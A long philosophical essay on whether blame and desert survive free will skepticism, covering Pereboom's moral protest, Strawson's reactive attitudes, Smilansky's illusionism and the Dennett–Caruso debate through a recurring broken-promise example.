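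The protest is normally part of the kind of exchange Karl's neighbour could have with him about his reasons. Pereboom and Caruso add that the victim can ask the wrongdoer to consider what the act shows about her own intentions and character.

Pereboom justifies the protest by three aims: people whom wrongdoing harms or threatens have a right to protect themselves, they may want to reconcile with the wrongdoer, and they have an interest in her "moral formation", the improvement of her character. The right of self-protection matters most when protest hurts the wrongdoer. Nelkin points out that even forward-looking blame can cause psychological pain, which needs a justification even when nobody intends it. Pereboom holds that self-defence justifies only as much harm as protection requires. By that standard, Marc may upset Lena by telling her how she harmed him, but he may not humiliate her.

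Pereboom developed the proposal in *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* (2021), where he treats blame as a stance. Pamela Hieronymi, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes his description of the stance as "a posture of mind", a way of opposing someone for acting immorally or being disposed to. Marc could therefore take up the stance before he spoke to Lena. Pereboom's models are Mahatma Gandhi and Martin Luther King, whom he presents as protesting without anger. The chapter *The Stance of Moral Protest* adds a fourth aim, restoring the integrity of the victims. Protest may also aim beyond the wrongdoer, at a better family life or a more just society.

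He leaves anger out for two reasons. He thinks moral anger typically presupposes basic desert, so it would tend to fade in people who stopped believing in desert. He also cites studies in which angry responses made matters worse, and argues that people can change their emotional habits, individually and as a culture.

### The broken promise, with and without desert

If Marc responds in the ordinary way, he rings Lena on Friday night, furious, and tells her she is selfish. He thinks she deserves to hear it. She says she assumed he would find somebody else, and he hangs up. By Sunday she feels terrible and comes round to apologise. He accepts the apology but ignores her messages for another fortnight, because he doesn't think she has suffered enough.

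Now suppose Marc follows Pereboom. He rings her and asks what happened. If she had been in a car crash, he would have no complaint. When she mentions the concert, he tells her that this was no reason to leave him without help, that he has lost his chance of the job, and that he can't count on her if she breaks promises whenever a better offer comes along. He asks what she is going to do about it. She is ashamed, writes to the company to explain why he missed the interview, and offers to look after his daughter if they give him another date. Until she has shown that she means it, he asks his sister to look after the girl instead.

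The two conversations could be nearly equally unpleasant. The clearest difference is the fortnight of silence. By then Lena had understood what she did and had apologised, so the silence protected nobody and did nothing to reform her or reconcile the friends. Marc could justify it only by saying that she deserved it. If he still doubted that she was sorry, he could keep his distance on Pereboom's view too, but only for as long as he doubted it.

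Even forgiveness remains possible, in a changed form. Many philosophers understand forgiveness as overcoming resentment, so a person who felt no resentment would have nothing to overcome. Pereboom suggests that Marc forgives Lena when he renounces his stance of protest against her.

The promise itself is harder to account for, because most people would say that Lena had an obligation to turn up. In answer to Nelkin's worry about friendship without obligations, Pereboom proposes that a friend has a commitment to help, meaning a recommendation she makes to herself and resolves to honour. If she looks likely to abandon it, the other friend may appropriately protest. Pereboom also uses protest to explain wrongness. On his account, an act is wrong if its value is so low, compared with the alternatives, that someone in the right position would be justified in protesting, partly for the sake of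 protection, reconciliation and moral formation.

As Pereboom admits, this means that the wrongness of an act cannot justify the protest. This is awkward, because "it was wrong" is the first reason Marc would give. He could instead point out, for example, that he was relying on Lena and that she didn't even ring. But if "can" has its weak sense in "ought implies can", he has a simpler option. Lena would have turned up if she had chosen to, so he can say that she ought to have, and protest because she didn't.

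### Sorrow, resolve and joy

After the first phone call Lena felt guilty. If guilt includes the thought that one deserves to feel bad, a hard determinist cannot consistently feel it. Pereboom would replace it with regret, which he defines as a painful response to one's own wrongdoing that does not include the thought of deserving the pain. The philosopher Hilary Bok, in a comparison Trakakis quotes, explains how such pain can be appropriate without being a punishment. When a relationship with someone we love collapses, we suffer because we understand what we have lost, not because we think we should be punished. In the same way, Lena may suffer because she understands what she did to Marc.

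People who have done nothing wrong can also be heartbroken, so the comparison does not by itself distinguish Lena's pain from Marc's disappointment at missing the interview. Trakakis adds that the sorrow is about having been the one who did wrong. Like guilt, this sorrow makes Lena want to make amends and to become someone who would not do it again. But if she is still tormenting herself a year later, long after making it up to Marc, a friend who rejects desert can tell her that the pain no longer serves any purpose, while a friend who believes in desert may have to ask whether she has suffered enough.

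Pereboom would replace moral anger with resolve. He thinks that if people stay convinced that slavery or abuse is wrong, this conviction can make them determined to resist it. Trakakis suggests that hurt and alarm would help, particularly in the victims. Pereboom and Caruso also mention concern, disappointment and sorrow. These would suit Marc, who has no great injustice to fight and mainly feels let down.

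Gratitude may presuppose that someone deserves praise. Trakakis follows Pereboom in suggesting that happiness and joy could replace gratitude, but joy alone is a poor substitute. If Marc's sister leaves work early to rescue his afternoon, he is thankful to her, not just glad as he might be about good weather. Pereboom and Caruso argue that he can keep this thankfulness, because we can be thankful to a small child for a kindness without supposing that the child deserves praise in the basic sense.

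Marc can also go on praising his sister. Pereboom thinks praise strengthens the disposition to act well and lets people celebrate what has gone right between them, which is the counterpart of reconciliation after a wrong. So hard determinists give up less of gratitude than of anger. They can still thank and praise people for what they did, and need only drop the claim that people deserve it.

### Would morality be purer without credit?

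The philosopher Saul Smilansky argued in *The ethical advantages of hard determinism* (1994) that hard determinism would make a purer morality possible, although he doubts that most people could live with the truth about free will. According to Trakakis, Smilansky divides ordinary morality into a substantive part, about what people ought to do, and an "accountancy" part, about the praise and blame they earn by doing it. A hard determinist keeps only the substantive part. If she turns down the concert, she does it for Marc's sake, knowing that she will deserve no credit for it and would have deserved no blame for going.

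Pereboom's first doubt is that it seems possible to believe in desert without letting that belief influence one's moral decisions. His second is that a hard determinist may be just as preoccupied with herself, because she can worry about whether she is morally worthy. She might judge her worth by how far moral reasons guide her and how willing she is to examine and correct her conduct.

Trakakis replies that these worries are still a better motive than wanting a reward. Someone who wants to become a better person will keep her promise even if nobody will hear about it, whereas someone who wants praise may not. He thinks only that hard determinists are more likely to have the better motive. This is more plausible than Smilansky's claim that believers in desert are always at least tacitly concerned with their own moral standing.

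But Pereboom's proposal weakens Smilansky's argument, because people who reject desert would still praise one another, and praise is pleasant whether or not anybody deserves it. A hard determinist could look after Marc's daughter mainly for the pleasure of being called kind.

### Is protest too weak?

Critics worry that people without moral anger would put up with too much. Anger makes victims stand up to those who mistreat them, and it shows wrongdoers that the matter is serious. Pereboom can point out that Gandhi and King were not passive. But their protests were organised campaigns, and few of us have their self-control when a friend lets us down or a stranger attacks us.

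Pereboom adds a "measured aggressive stance" for dangerous situations, because defending oneself is risky and may require an aggressive state of mind. He thinks such a state is justified if the other person wrongly poses a threat, even if that person isn't morally responsible for it. Unlike moral anger, it does not include the thought that the attacker deserves pain. He also applies this to slavery. Slave owners used violence to stop the people they enslaved from taking any such stance, and he regards the lasting resentment this produced as a further abuse.

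None of this would help Marc if Lena laughed at him. He could still stop relying on her, warn their friends not to rely on her, and eventually drop her. To justify these responses, he needs only evidence that she is unreliable and doesn't care. Someone who believes in desert can add that Lena ought to be miserable, but has no better way of making her care. Pereboom's proposal is weaker mainly because it does not allow Marc to hurt her when that would do no good.

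### Does protest require pretence?

A hard determinist who expresses blame might seem to be pretending, and one option that Trakakis mentions would involve pretence. Someone could express moral anger for its good effects while knowing that the belief in desert behind it is false. Lena might then feel as cheated as Bennett's careless boy would if he learned that his teacher had only pretended to be angry.

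Moral protest doesn't need any such deception. Marc really thinks Lena treated him badly and wants her to stop. He could tell her everything he believes about free will and still make the same complaint. But if he has accepted Haji's argument and says "you ought to have come", he should mean only that it would have been better if she had. Unless he explains this, she will take him to mean something stronger.

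Hieronymi objects that anger is a reaction to someone's attitude, not something people adopt for a purpose. Her example is a man whose self-esteem depends on not having to compete with women on equal terms. He complains about "lowering our standards" to promote them, without seeing that he holds women to higher standards than men. She does not believe he can avoid thinking this way, but his attitude is still disrespectful, and she resents it. Her resentment is not meant to punish or improve him. She compares it to a parent's pride, which builds teenagers' self-esteem even though no parent can feel proud for that purpose.

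If Hieronymi is right, one kind of anger involves no claim about desert and has no aim. Pereboom officially allows for anger without retribution, but advises people to train themselves out of it because of its bad effects. Hieronymi answers that if anger makes people defensive, perhaps they should learn to be less fragile. She also wonders whether the studies he cites measured the effects of anger or of graceless accusation. If it was graceless accusation, calm but condescending criticism may be no better than anger.

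A hard determinist can accept most of this. Marc may be angry with Lena simply because she treated him as if he didn't matter, and he need not pretend to be calmer than he is. But what he says in anger may hurt her, and then he needs a reason for saying it. Hieronymi's account therefore makes the substitute for blame more natural, because Marc has to justify only what he does about his anger.

### Dennett and Caruso on the same broken promise

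The substitute may resemble blame so closely that it doesn't need the separate name "pseudo-blame". In *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, Fischer remarks that Pereboom's skeptic could keep "just about everything" in our responsibility practices, or everything worth keeping. Fischer, a compatibilist, is surprised that their views are so close.

In *Just Deserts* (2021), Caruso and Dennett debate a promise made on a Monday and broken by Friday. Dennett rejects retributivism as "a hopeless muddle" but insists that his blame for the broken promise is backward-looking. He also thinks the promise-breaker deserves to suffer some negative consequences, and says that if this isn't basic desert, "so much the worse for basic desert". People who can control themselves know that others will hold them to account, and Dennett believes they have tacitly accepted this as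 a condition of political freedom.

Caruso accepts that a normal adult has a kind of control that a severely ill person lacks. But he argues that the adult's character and reasons for acting ultimately come from factors the adult did not control. Dennett replies that this does not matter. He thinks the past does not control anyone, because controlling someone requires monitoring his behaviour and adjusting interventions in response, which the past cannot do. Children grow into self-control, partly through luck, and once they have it, other people may fairly expect them to use it. In the excerpt reprinted by Closer To Truth as *Book Excerpt Just Deserts*, Caruso says it is fundamentally unfair to hold people truly deserving of blame or punishment for what is ultimately beyond their control. He too, however, accepts moral protest and the detention of dangerous criminals.

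Caruso and Dennett mean different things by "backward-looking". Marc's protest is also about the past, since he would have no complaint if Lena had kept her promise on Friday. Both agree that Marc must look to the past to know whom to blame and for what. But Caruso denies that the past alone could justify making Lena suffer, and Dennett's own justification refers to the benefits of a society whose members can rely on one another.

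Dennett compares punishment to a red card in football, arguing that the game could not survive without such penalties. Pereboom objected in 2017 that penalties justified only by their results are incentives, and that calling them deserved adds nothing. In his foreword to *Just Deserts*, he concedes that judges could arguably regard penalties as deserved if they considered only the offence, as a referee considers only the foul.

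The foreword also contains a case that separates this desert from the basic kind. A man on a remote island murders everyone else there. He is too full of hatred to reform, he can't leave, and nobody will ever visit. If he still deserves punishment, he deserves it in the basic sense, because no society is left for a rule to benefit. Caruso thinks many people have this intuition. Dennett doubts that the idea of basic desert is so widespread.

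### Revising the concept or dropping it

Manuel Vargas, like Dennett, would keep the language of desert and justify holding people responsible by its effects. But he more readily admits that this changes what people mean. He accepts that common ideas of responsibility require a kind of freedom we probably don't have. He thinks we should drop that requirement and keep the rest, because holding people responsible is valuable without it.

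People have revised other concepts in this way. "Atom" once meant something indivisible, but physicists kept the word after they split atoms, since the things they had been studying were still there. By contrast, hardly anyone proposed to redefine "witch" as a woman who sells herbs and mutters to herself, though some of the women called witches did both. Once people stopped believing in magic, the word had lost its main use, and it was a dangerous thing to call someone.

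Vargas thinks responsibility is more like "atom", a concept we revised but kept, because children, kleptomaniacs and ordinary adults still differ in ways that matter to how we should treat them. Caruso can reply that "desert" by itself is more like "witch", a concept we abandoned. He asks whether talk of just deserts makes sense without its retributive meaning. If a judge says a burglar deserves three years in prison, most listeners will not take this as a remark about useful rules.

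Both could be right, since a hard determinist can keep a revised concept of responsibility and stop using the word "deserves". But the two views also differ on when blame is justified. On Vargas's view, Marc may blame Lena because she broke a promise without an excuse, and the general practice of blaming people in such cases does good. He need not ask what this particular complaint will achieve. On Pereboom's view, he needs a reason connected with protection, reconciliation or reform. If Lena has already understood and made amends, Vargas's rule might still allow some blame, while Pereboom would allow it only as a step towards reconciliation.

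### Can people deserve protest?

In *Free Will Skeptics Can Have Their Basic Desert and Eat It Too* (2022), Leigh Vicens argues that even skeptics can believe in basic desert, provided they hold that people deserve protest rather than punishment. She starts from cases in which protest achieves nothing. Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German pastor who joined the resistance to Hitler, gave the Nazi salute to avoid endangering a conspiracy. Robert Adams imagines that he had refused. Adams thinks the refusal would have been admirable, though dangerous and useless, because it would have symbolised what Bonhoeffer was for and against.

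Protest can have a point without having good effects, but that does not show that anybody deserves it. Vicens recognizes this and adds that, for protest to be deserved, the reasons for it must lie in the wrongdoer and what he did. If a wife who is always late complains that her husband has made them late, her complaint is out of place only because of her own record, which has no bearing on what he deserves. But if someone's actions show that he regards an ethnic group as inferior, his attitude is itself a reason to take a stand against him, whether or not he could help it.

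Vicens illustrates this with a version of Caruso and Morris's divine judge. The judge shows the dead the evil they did and condemns it, but he reforms them all instead of punishing them, and they live in harmony from then on. If the condemnation still seems fitting, people can deserve protest even if they had no free will. But she thinks only free agents could deserve suffering imposed as payback.

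A reviewer asked Vicens whether this was just a minor clarification that any skeptic could accept. She answered that her justification for protest differs from Pereboom's, which appeals to its aims. His account has trouble when protest can't achieve those aims. He says we can protest against the dead to mark their conduct as immoral, perhaps with the further aim of general moral improvement. But suppose Lena dies on her way home from the concert, and Marc, alone in his kitchen, says she treated him shabbily. Nobody hears his protest, so it improves nobody, but Vicens can still call it fitting.

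Whether this makes Vicens a believer in basic desert depends on how the term is defined. According to Hieronymi, Pereboom's 2021 definition concerns harm or treatment that people experience as painful. Marc's words in the kitchen hurt nobody, so he could accept that they are fitting and still deny basic desert in this sense. If Lena were alive to hear them, they would hurt, and Vicens would have to say whether Lena deserved the pain as well as the protest. If Vicens said she did, her view would be closer to McKenna's than to the skeptics'. If Vicens said she didn't, Marc would need some further reason to say the words to Lena's face, and Pereboom's aims could supply one.

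### Where the disagreement affects people

If two people would let Marc do the same things for the same reasons, they disagree only about words. Much of the argument about whether protest is really blame is verbal in this way, and so is part of the argument about "free will". Pereboom complains that if accepting some useful kind of responsibility made someone a compatibilist, virtually every philosopher in the debate would be one, including him. Yet about 12 per cent of the philosophers in a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers denied free will and thought it incompatible with determinism. McKenna argues in *Further Reflections on The Free Will Debate and Basic Desert* that the two sides could still disagree about freedom even if nobody mentioned basic desert, though Nelkin and Pereboom have disputed this.

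Other disagreements would affect how people are treated. A retributivist can justify making the island murderer suffer, or continuing Marc's fortnight of silence, even when this helps no one. Dennett, Caruso and Pereboom all reject that justification, but they disagree with one another about offenders who understand the rules and break them. Dennett sees a large difference between locking up a madman for public safety and locking up a culprit as punishment. According to *Just Deserts*, Philosophy Now's review of the debate, he thinks it pointless to quarantine a tax evader or an embezzler, and would jail them for flouting the rules of the "Moral Agents Club".

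Pereboom accepts fines as a deterrent, and probably short prison terms, as long as they leave the offender able to live reasonably well. He thinks that if the state went beyond that limit, it would be using the offender merely as a means to other people's safety. Dennett might defend a longer sentence for the embezzler if the rules wouldn't work without it. Such a disagreement need not be about desert, since two people could agree that the embezzler deserves nothing in the basic sense and still disagree about how much a state may make him suffer to deter others. Pereboom says in his foreword that it isn't clear whether Dennett and Caruso disagree about the treatment of criminals because only Dennett appeals to desert, or for some other reason.

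## Can blame be given up, or kept without desert?

Dennett, Caruso and Pereboom write as if people could change how they blame one another once they had settled the arguments. P. F. Strawson doubted this in his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. He thought that blame comes from how much we care what other people feel towards us, and that no theory about the causes of behaviour could stop us caring. Most hard determinists have tried to show that he was wrong. A few prefer to accept nearly everything he said, deny that anyone deserves blame, and let people go on blaming one another.

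### What the optimists left out

Strawson divided philosophers into optimists, who think that moral responsibility would survive the truth of determinism, and pessimists, who think it would not. Hard determinists and libertarians are both pessimists. He also mentioned "the genuine moral sceptic", who thinks that the idea of responsibility applies to nobody, whether or not determinism is true. He placed himself in a fourth group, those who do not know what determinism is.

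Strawson's optimists are influence theorists such as Nowell-Smith, whom he cites. They hold that the only freedom blame and punishment require is the absence of compulsion, insanity and similar conditions. The pessimist grants that people have this freedom, but asks why having it should justify blame. If the only answer is that blame keeps people in order, the pessimist thinks it is the wrong sort of answer, and Strawson agrees. But the pessimist concludes that blame needs a kind of freedom that determinism rules out, while Strawson thinks the missing thing is much more familiar.

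If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you would resent him only if he had acted out of contempt. Similarly, you are grateful to someone who meant to help you, but not to someone whose selfish plan happened to do you good. We demand some goodwill from one another, and the reactive attitudes are our responses to whether people show it. Indignation is resentment on another person's behalf, and guilt is what we feel when we have failed someone. For Strawson, blame and punishment express these attitudes, and an optimist who treats blame and punishment only as methods of control has forgotten this.

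### Excuses, exemptions and the objective attitude

We can defend someone who has caused an injury by excusing what he did. If he trod on your hand, for example, he may not have known it was there, or somebody may have pushed him. Such an excuse shows that he bore you no ill will, so you have nothing to resent. But you still expect goodwill from him, and you would resent it if he later trod on your hand for fun.

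Or we may exempt the person himself, because he is only a child, has severe schizophrenia or acted under hypnosis. We then stop making the usual demand of him, at least for a while, and take what Strawson calls the objective attitude. We see him as someone to manage, treat, cure or train, or perhaps just to avoid. We may fear him, pity him, fight him or even love him in some ways, but we cannot resent him, forgive him or quarrel with him. People can also take this attitude towards ordinary adults, to escape the strains of a relationship, to help with a policy or out of curiosity. Marc might do it if he got tired of arguing with Lena, but he could not keep it up for long and remain her friend.

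With these distinctions, Strawson asks how determinism could give us a reason to abandon the reactive attitudes.

1. It would have to show that everyone who causes an injury has an excuse, or that everyone is exempt, or that we should take the objective attitude even towards normal adults.
2. It does not show that everyone has an excuse. In a determined world, people can still hurt each other knowingly and out of spite.
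3. It does not show that everyone is exempt, because we exempt people for being abnormal, and not everyone can be abnormal.
4. We could not take the objective attitude towards everyone all the time, and determinism would not make it rational to do so if we could.

He adds that we gradually come to hold children responsible as they grow up, though nobody thinks their behaviour gradually stops having causes. Similarly, a psychoanalyst who frees a patient from a neurosis makes the patient's behaviour intelligible in terms of his conscious purposes, but that behaviour still has causes.

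The third step is too quick, as Strawson partly admits. We exempt people with dementia because of what they cannot do, so if a disease gave everyone dementia, nobody would be a suitable target for blame, even though dementia would then be normal. But determinism does not leave people unable to reason or understand one another. To conclude that everyone is exempt, a hard determinist has to find something else that responsibility requires and that determinism takes away from all of us.

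### Could people stop resenting one another?

The fourth step combines three claims that need separate answers. Strawson thinks that we cannot give up the reactive attitudes, that we would be worse off if we did, and that nothing outside the practice of holding people responsible can call it into question.

Strawson allows that a world without attitudes such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, hurt feelings and adult love involves no contradiction, but calls it "practically inconceivable" for people as they are. He is probably right about the whole range, but hardly any skeptic wants to lose all of it. Pereboom would give up only those forms of resentment, indignation and guilt that involve desert, and replace them with protest, sorrow and resolve. Strawson argues that resentment, indignation and guilt go together. Someone who resented every injury to himself but never minded injuries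 to others would be a "moral solipsist", and we can barely imagine such a person. This suggests that the three would disappear together, but not that gratitude and love would disappear with them.

Giving up resentment also doesn't commit anyone to the objective attitude, which treats a person as someone to be managed or trained. When Marc calmly tells Lena that a concert was no reason to leave him without help, he isn't treating her that way, because he expects her to understand him and to answer.

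Even if Marc could not stop resenting Lena, he could still answer her messages. Strawson could not determine by reflection alone how far people's reactions would change if they came to doubt free will, because that has to be tested by experiment.

### Would life be worse?

Strawson says that if people could choose whether to keep the reactive attitudes, they should decide by weighing "the gains and losses to human life", and the truth of determinism would make no difference. He expects the losses from giving them up to be enormous, because ordinary relationships expose us to these attitudes.

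This would give us a reason to keep resenting people, but not a reason to think that anyone deserves it, just as the comfort of believing in an afterlife is no evidence that there is one. The gains and losses also fall on different people. Karl, who is three years into a prison sentence that does no good, might not find that the practice enriches his life. Strawson groups our readiness to let offenders suffer with resentment and indignation, so a fair assessment would have to include prisons as well as friendships.

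Pereboom denies that the losses would be large, since he thinks friendship can be sustained by protest, thankfulness and love. But critics argue that relationships depend on more than emotions. Coates (2018), in *Hard incompatibilism and the participant attitude*, argues that if hard incompatibilism is true, we cannot make sense of promissory obligation, the significance of consent, or the idea that paternalism is pro tanto wrong, meaning there is always a reason against it, even when other reasons outweigh it. He concludes that hard incompatibilists would have to revise our relationships radically.

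In all three examples, a person's decision changes what other people may do, because the decision was that person's to make. Marc had no claim on Lena's Friday afternoon until she promised to look after his daughter, and her promise alone gave him one. The surgeon may operate on Marc's knee if he agrees, but not if he refuses, even if the operation would do him good. If his sister thinks he is about to waste his savings on a café, she may argue with him, but she would need a very good reason to hide his bank card. A person we merely manage has interests, but lacks this authority over what others may do. Strawson saw a similar danger in the optimists' picture, remarking that a recommendation to treat everyone as an object of policy could be addressed only to the powerful.

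Turning this into an argument against skeptics requires a premise that connects the authority of people's decisions with the free will skeptics deny. One such premise might be that a decision has authority only if the person who makes it is its ultimate source.

The best reply is to reject that premise. Before an operation, a doctor checks that the patient understands what will happen, can weigh the risks, and isn't acting under pressure, but not whether he created his own character. In one version of the Professor Plum case, neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life. Someone who is certain that this Plum does not deserve blame for murder will still think that a surgeon must ask him before operating on his knee. It would also be wrong for his sister to hide his bank card. Consent and desert therefore seem to require different kinds of control. Plum's consent would not be valid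 if the surgeon herself had pressed a button to make him agree, but that is because consent is supposed to protect patients from surgeons.

Promises are harder for a skeptic. Pereboom's idea that a friend makes a commitment to herself doesn't explain why Marc in particular has a claim on Lena. A skeptic who adopts the weak sense of "can" has a better explanation. Lena owed it to Marc to come because she was able to, she had invited him to rely on her, and he did. Coates's conclusion is therefore a serious worry for skeptics who give up obligation along with desert, but much less so for those who give up only desert.

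### Can determinism count against blame?

The third claim protects blame from philosophical criticism. We can ask whether Marc's anger is fair, or whether a whole community blames people too readily, but Strawson thinks these questions all arise inside the practice of blaming. He says the practice as a whole neither needs nor permits a rational justification from outside. He compares it with induction, the habit of expecting the future to resemble the past. People can refine their methods of induction, but they did not choose to rely on it and could not stop.

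Philosophers disagree about whether this is a defence of blame. Coates reads the lecture as a modest transcendental argument for the legitimacy of our responsibility practices. Roughly, such an argument defends something by showing that we cannot do without it. *Are Our Moral Responsibility Practices Justified?* rejects this reading and denies that Strawson's argument justifies the practices, at least in his own sense of "justification". If that is right, Strawson has given a hard determinist no reason to think that Karl deserves blame, and has said only that asking for such a reason is pointless.

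The comparison with induction is also weaker than it looks. Nobody can check whether the past is a good guide to the future without relying on the past. But we can test the belief that Karl deserves to suffer against evidence and arguments that do not assume it.

Pereboom replies more directly that the criticism comes from inside the practice. Latham and Tierney (2022), in *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism*, quote his main premise, that when we exempt one person, the practice itself requires us to exempt anyone else whose situation does not differ in a morally relevant way. We exempt Plum when neuroscientists manipulate him. If no relevant difference separates him from an ordinary person in a determined world, then by our own standards we must exempt that person too, and then everyone else. Hill (2024), in *Strawsonian Hard Determinism*, reports Pereboom's comparison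 with racism. Racist practices depend on beliefs about how the races differ, so discovering that they do not differ in these ways undermines the practices, even if the discovery comes from outside them.

Strawson's own list of exemptions helps Pereboom, because some of them concern how a person came to be as he is. The list includes people whose minds others have "systematically perverted", and Strawson says we tend to take the objective attitude towards someone "peculiarly unfortunate in his formative circumstances". If a person's history can exempt him, a hard determinist can fairly ask why only an unusual history should. A Strawsonian might answer that a terrible upbringing matters because it damages someone's ability to take part in relationships. That is often true, but Plum's abilities are intact, and many people still want to exempt him.

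Strawson also says that people who think determinism would make it rational to give up the reactive attitudes have never managed to explain how its falsity would make it rational to keep them. This is a difficulty for libertarians, and for hard determinists who think that a little chance would restore desert, but not for Pereboom, who agrees that chance would not help. So determinism could still count against blame by the standards of our practice of blaming. Whether it does depends on how sure we are that manipulated Plum is blameless, and McKenna has given reasons for being unsure.

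### Smilansky's illusionism

Someone who agreed with Pereboom that nobody deserves blame, and with Strawson that we would live badly without it, might decide to keep quiet about the first claim. Saul Smilansky defends a view of this kind, which he calls illusionism.

In *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism*, Smilansky (2025) assumes that nobody has libertarian free will, whether or not determinism is true, and thinks that compatibilists and hard determinists are each partly right about what follows. He complains that many writers take him for a hard determinist who adds some compatibilism for practical purposes. It would be monstrous to punish a one-year-old for waking his parents because he wants milk, but reasonable to punish a seventeen-year-old for doing the same. A woman who compulsively washes her hands gains an important freedom if therapy cures her, even if everything in her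 life, including the therapy's success, has deterministic causes. Smilansky thinks that respect for persons requires us to take such differences seriously, but he agrees with hard determinists that nobody has the deeper control that would make people fully deserving.

Illusionism is his answer to the question of what to do about this. Most people believe that they have libertarian free will, and he thinks this false belief does a great deal of good. He fears that without it people would lose much of their sense of achievement, moral worth and meaning in life. *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?* adds his worry that people need to believe in their own ultimate responsibility to keep a strong sense of duty. In a passage that The Information Philosopher quotes, he writes that "humanity is fortunately deceived on the free will issue".

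People already have this belief, so nobody has to plant it. Smilansky does not follow the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger, who recommended acting as if we were free while knowing that we are not. In another passage, reproduced on the blog Skeptic Ink, Smilansky calls it highly implausible that people could live with beliefs they fully realise are illusory. Trakakis explains that the illusion therefore has to be double: people must believe that they have free will, and they must not notice that the belief is false.

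### The person who knows the truth

This leaves out people who do notice, such as Smilansky. Trakakis asks how someone in this position can go on thinking of himself and others as free without deceiving himself. Smilansky told him in correspondence that, after years of work on the problem, he still has great difficulty internalising the absence of libertarian free will and its implications for people's moral worth. This is a believable way to live with the conclusion, but it also suggests that a person can accept it, at least intellectually, and still have friends, raise children and keep promises. If Smilansky can do this, other people may not need as much protection from it as he thinks.

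Illusionism also raises a problem of secrecy. Smilansky has written that a philosopher should not proclaim such findings to everyone, yet he has published them in books and articles. Trakakis jokingly asks why he doesn't write persuasive defences of libertarianism instead, with bad arguments if necessary. An illusionist has to divide people into those who may know why they blame one another and those who should not, which is the arrangement Williams objected to in theories that justify blame by its usefulness.

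Trakakis also objects, following Pereboom, that illusionism assumes the truth would do great damage. If people could reject desert and still love one another, work hard and keep their promises, they would not need the illusion. This objection puts the burden of proof on illusionists, but it does not show that Smilansky's fears are groundless.

The other objection is that the illusion harms offenders. People who believe that an offender deserves blame despise him and lock him up. Trakakis suggests that we may intentionally harm someone who does not deserve it only if we have very good reason to think that he himself will greatly benefit. Many punishments fail this test, and the death penalty is an obvious example.

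Trakakis's rule is too strict as a general principle. It would also forbid isolating the carrier of a dangerous disease to protect others, if isolation counts as intentional harm, and many acts of self-defence. But the objection needs only a weaker principle, that it is wrong to make people suffer more than protection requires when they do not deserve it. An illusionist knows that prisoners do not fully deserve their sentences, yet proposes to preserve the belief that makes everyone else content with them. He could campaign for milder prisons without giving his reason, but he would then have to persuade voters that offenders should suffer less while encouraging them to think that offenders deserve to suffer.

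### Hard determinists who would leave blame alone

In *Determinism, Self-Reference and Morality* (2001), the hard determinist T. P. Uschanov sees no need for a lie. He imagines a thief who tells a judge that determinism left him no choice but to steal. The judge replies that it leaves her no choice but to sentence him, and if he mentions his appalling childhood, she can mention her comfortable one. Christmas Humphreys, a Buddhist who was a British prosecutor and later a judge, similarly believed that karma had made him a prosecutor just as it had made other men criminals.

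Uschanov concludes that determinism cannot help anyone decide whether to hold people responsible, since that choice has causes too. This repeats the mistake of the idle argument. If the judge is open to reasons, what the thief tells her about his childhood may help cause a lighter sentence. And even if determinism excuses her for passing a harsh sentence, the sentence may still be a bad one. The judge's reply is a fair answer to a thief who blames her, but not to one who asks her to reconsider.

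He also says that he counts people as morally responsible whenever society normally does. On this view, being responsible just means being the person who goes to prison, pays the fine or loses his friends. Hill's counterexample is that the Nazis blamed Jews for all sorts of things, which did not make the Jews blameworthy. A theory of responsibility must treat a responsible person as an appropriate target of blame, not merely as a target.

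Hill uses this condition to build a hard determinism out of Strawson's own materials. His argument comes to this:

1. We cannot give up the reactive attitudes, and it would be very bad to do so.
2. To be morally responsible is to be an appropriate target of these attitudes.
3. Only considerations internal to our practices can threaten anyone's responsibility.
4. By the standards of those practices, determinism, or something close enough to it, means that nobody is an appropriate target.
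5. Determinism, or something close enough to it, is true.
6. Therefore nobody is morally responsible.

Strawson would accept the first three lines and reject the fourth, which Hill takes from Pereboom. Pereboom goes on to ask which of our practices we should change. Hill thinks we don't need to change any of them, because lacking responsibility is different from believing that we lack it. The belief might destroy our relationships, but the lack of responsibility would not, because we have never been responsible and have had friendships and quarrels anyway.

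Hill borrows this idea from the philosopher Bart Streumer, who argues that no normative judgment is true, including any judgment about what people ought to do or believe, and that nobody can believe this. In Streumer's view, people can only come close, by finding the arguments sound or by believing different parts of the theory at different times. Hill thinks we can come equally close to believing that nobody is responsible, though he expects only "a few strange philosophers" will want to.

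Many people have objected to Hill that, for Strawson, responsibility requires only that the practice exist. Hill replies by comparing this with Robert Adams's theory that an act is wrong if and only if it is contrary to the commands of a loving God. Someone who accepted this theory but thought that the only god was evil would have to conclude that nothing is wrong, whatever that god had commanded. In the same way, people can blame one another without anyone being an appropriate target. The reply shows that the view is consistent, but it leaves the fourth line as much in doubt as Plum's case does.

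### One manipulated man, or everybody

Latham and Tierney reject the fourth line. We can exempt Plum because neuroscientists manipulated him and still go on loving, thanking and resenting everybody else. But if we exempt him because the past and the laws of nature determined what he did, we must exempt everyone, including ourselves, and that practice will collapse or at least change a great deal. They think this difference is morally relevant, so our verdict on manipulated Plum does not carry over to people in a determined world.

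A hard determinist could try to make the cases match. If someone has manipulated every human being, including the neuroscientists, Latham and Tierney answer that it is no longer clear that Plum is blameless, because if he is, so is everybody. If Plum is instead the only person whose actions are determined, they are willing to exempt him, but nothing follows from this about a world in which everyone's actions are determined. They conclude that the manipulation argument fails either way.

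Latham and Tierney admit that the boundary is vague. The practice would probably also collapse if we had to exempt 99.9 per cent of people, and they do not say where the threshold lies. A more serious problem is that whether someone is exempt depends on how many other people are like him. Suppose neuroscientists program Plum in infancy and then program more and more other children in the same way. Plum is exempt while he is one of a few, but not once they have programmed nearly everyone. So he could become responsible for killing White because of what scientists did to strangers, although nothing about him, his reasoning or his crime has changed. Latham and Tierney say that a person's circumstances matter as well as his capacities, but this circumstance seems to have nothing to do with him.

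Hill accepts that their objection works against Pereboom but claims that it fails against his own view. He says they have shown that believing in universal blamelessness would make us give up the reactive attitudes, when they needed to show that universal blamelessness itself would require this. If people in a determined world never come to believe that they are blameless, their relationships are as safe as those of Plum's friends in the manipulation case.

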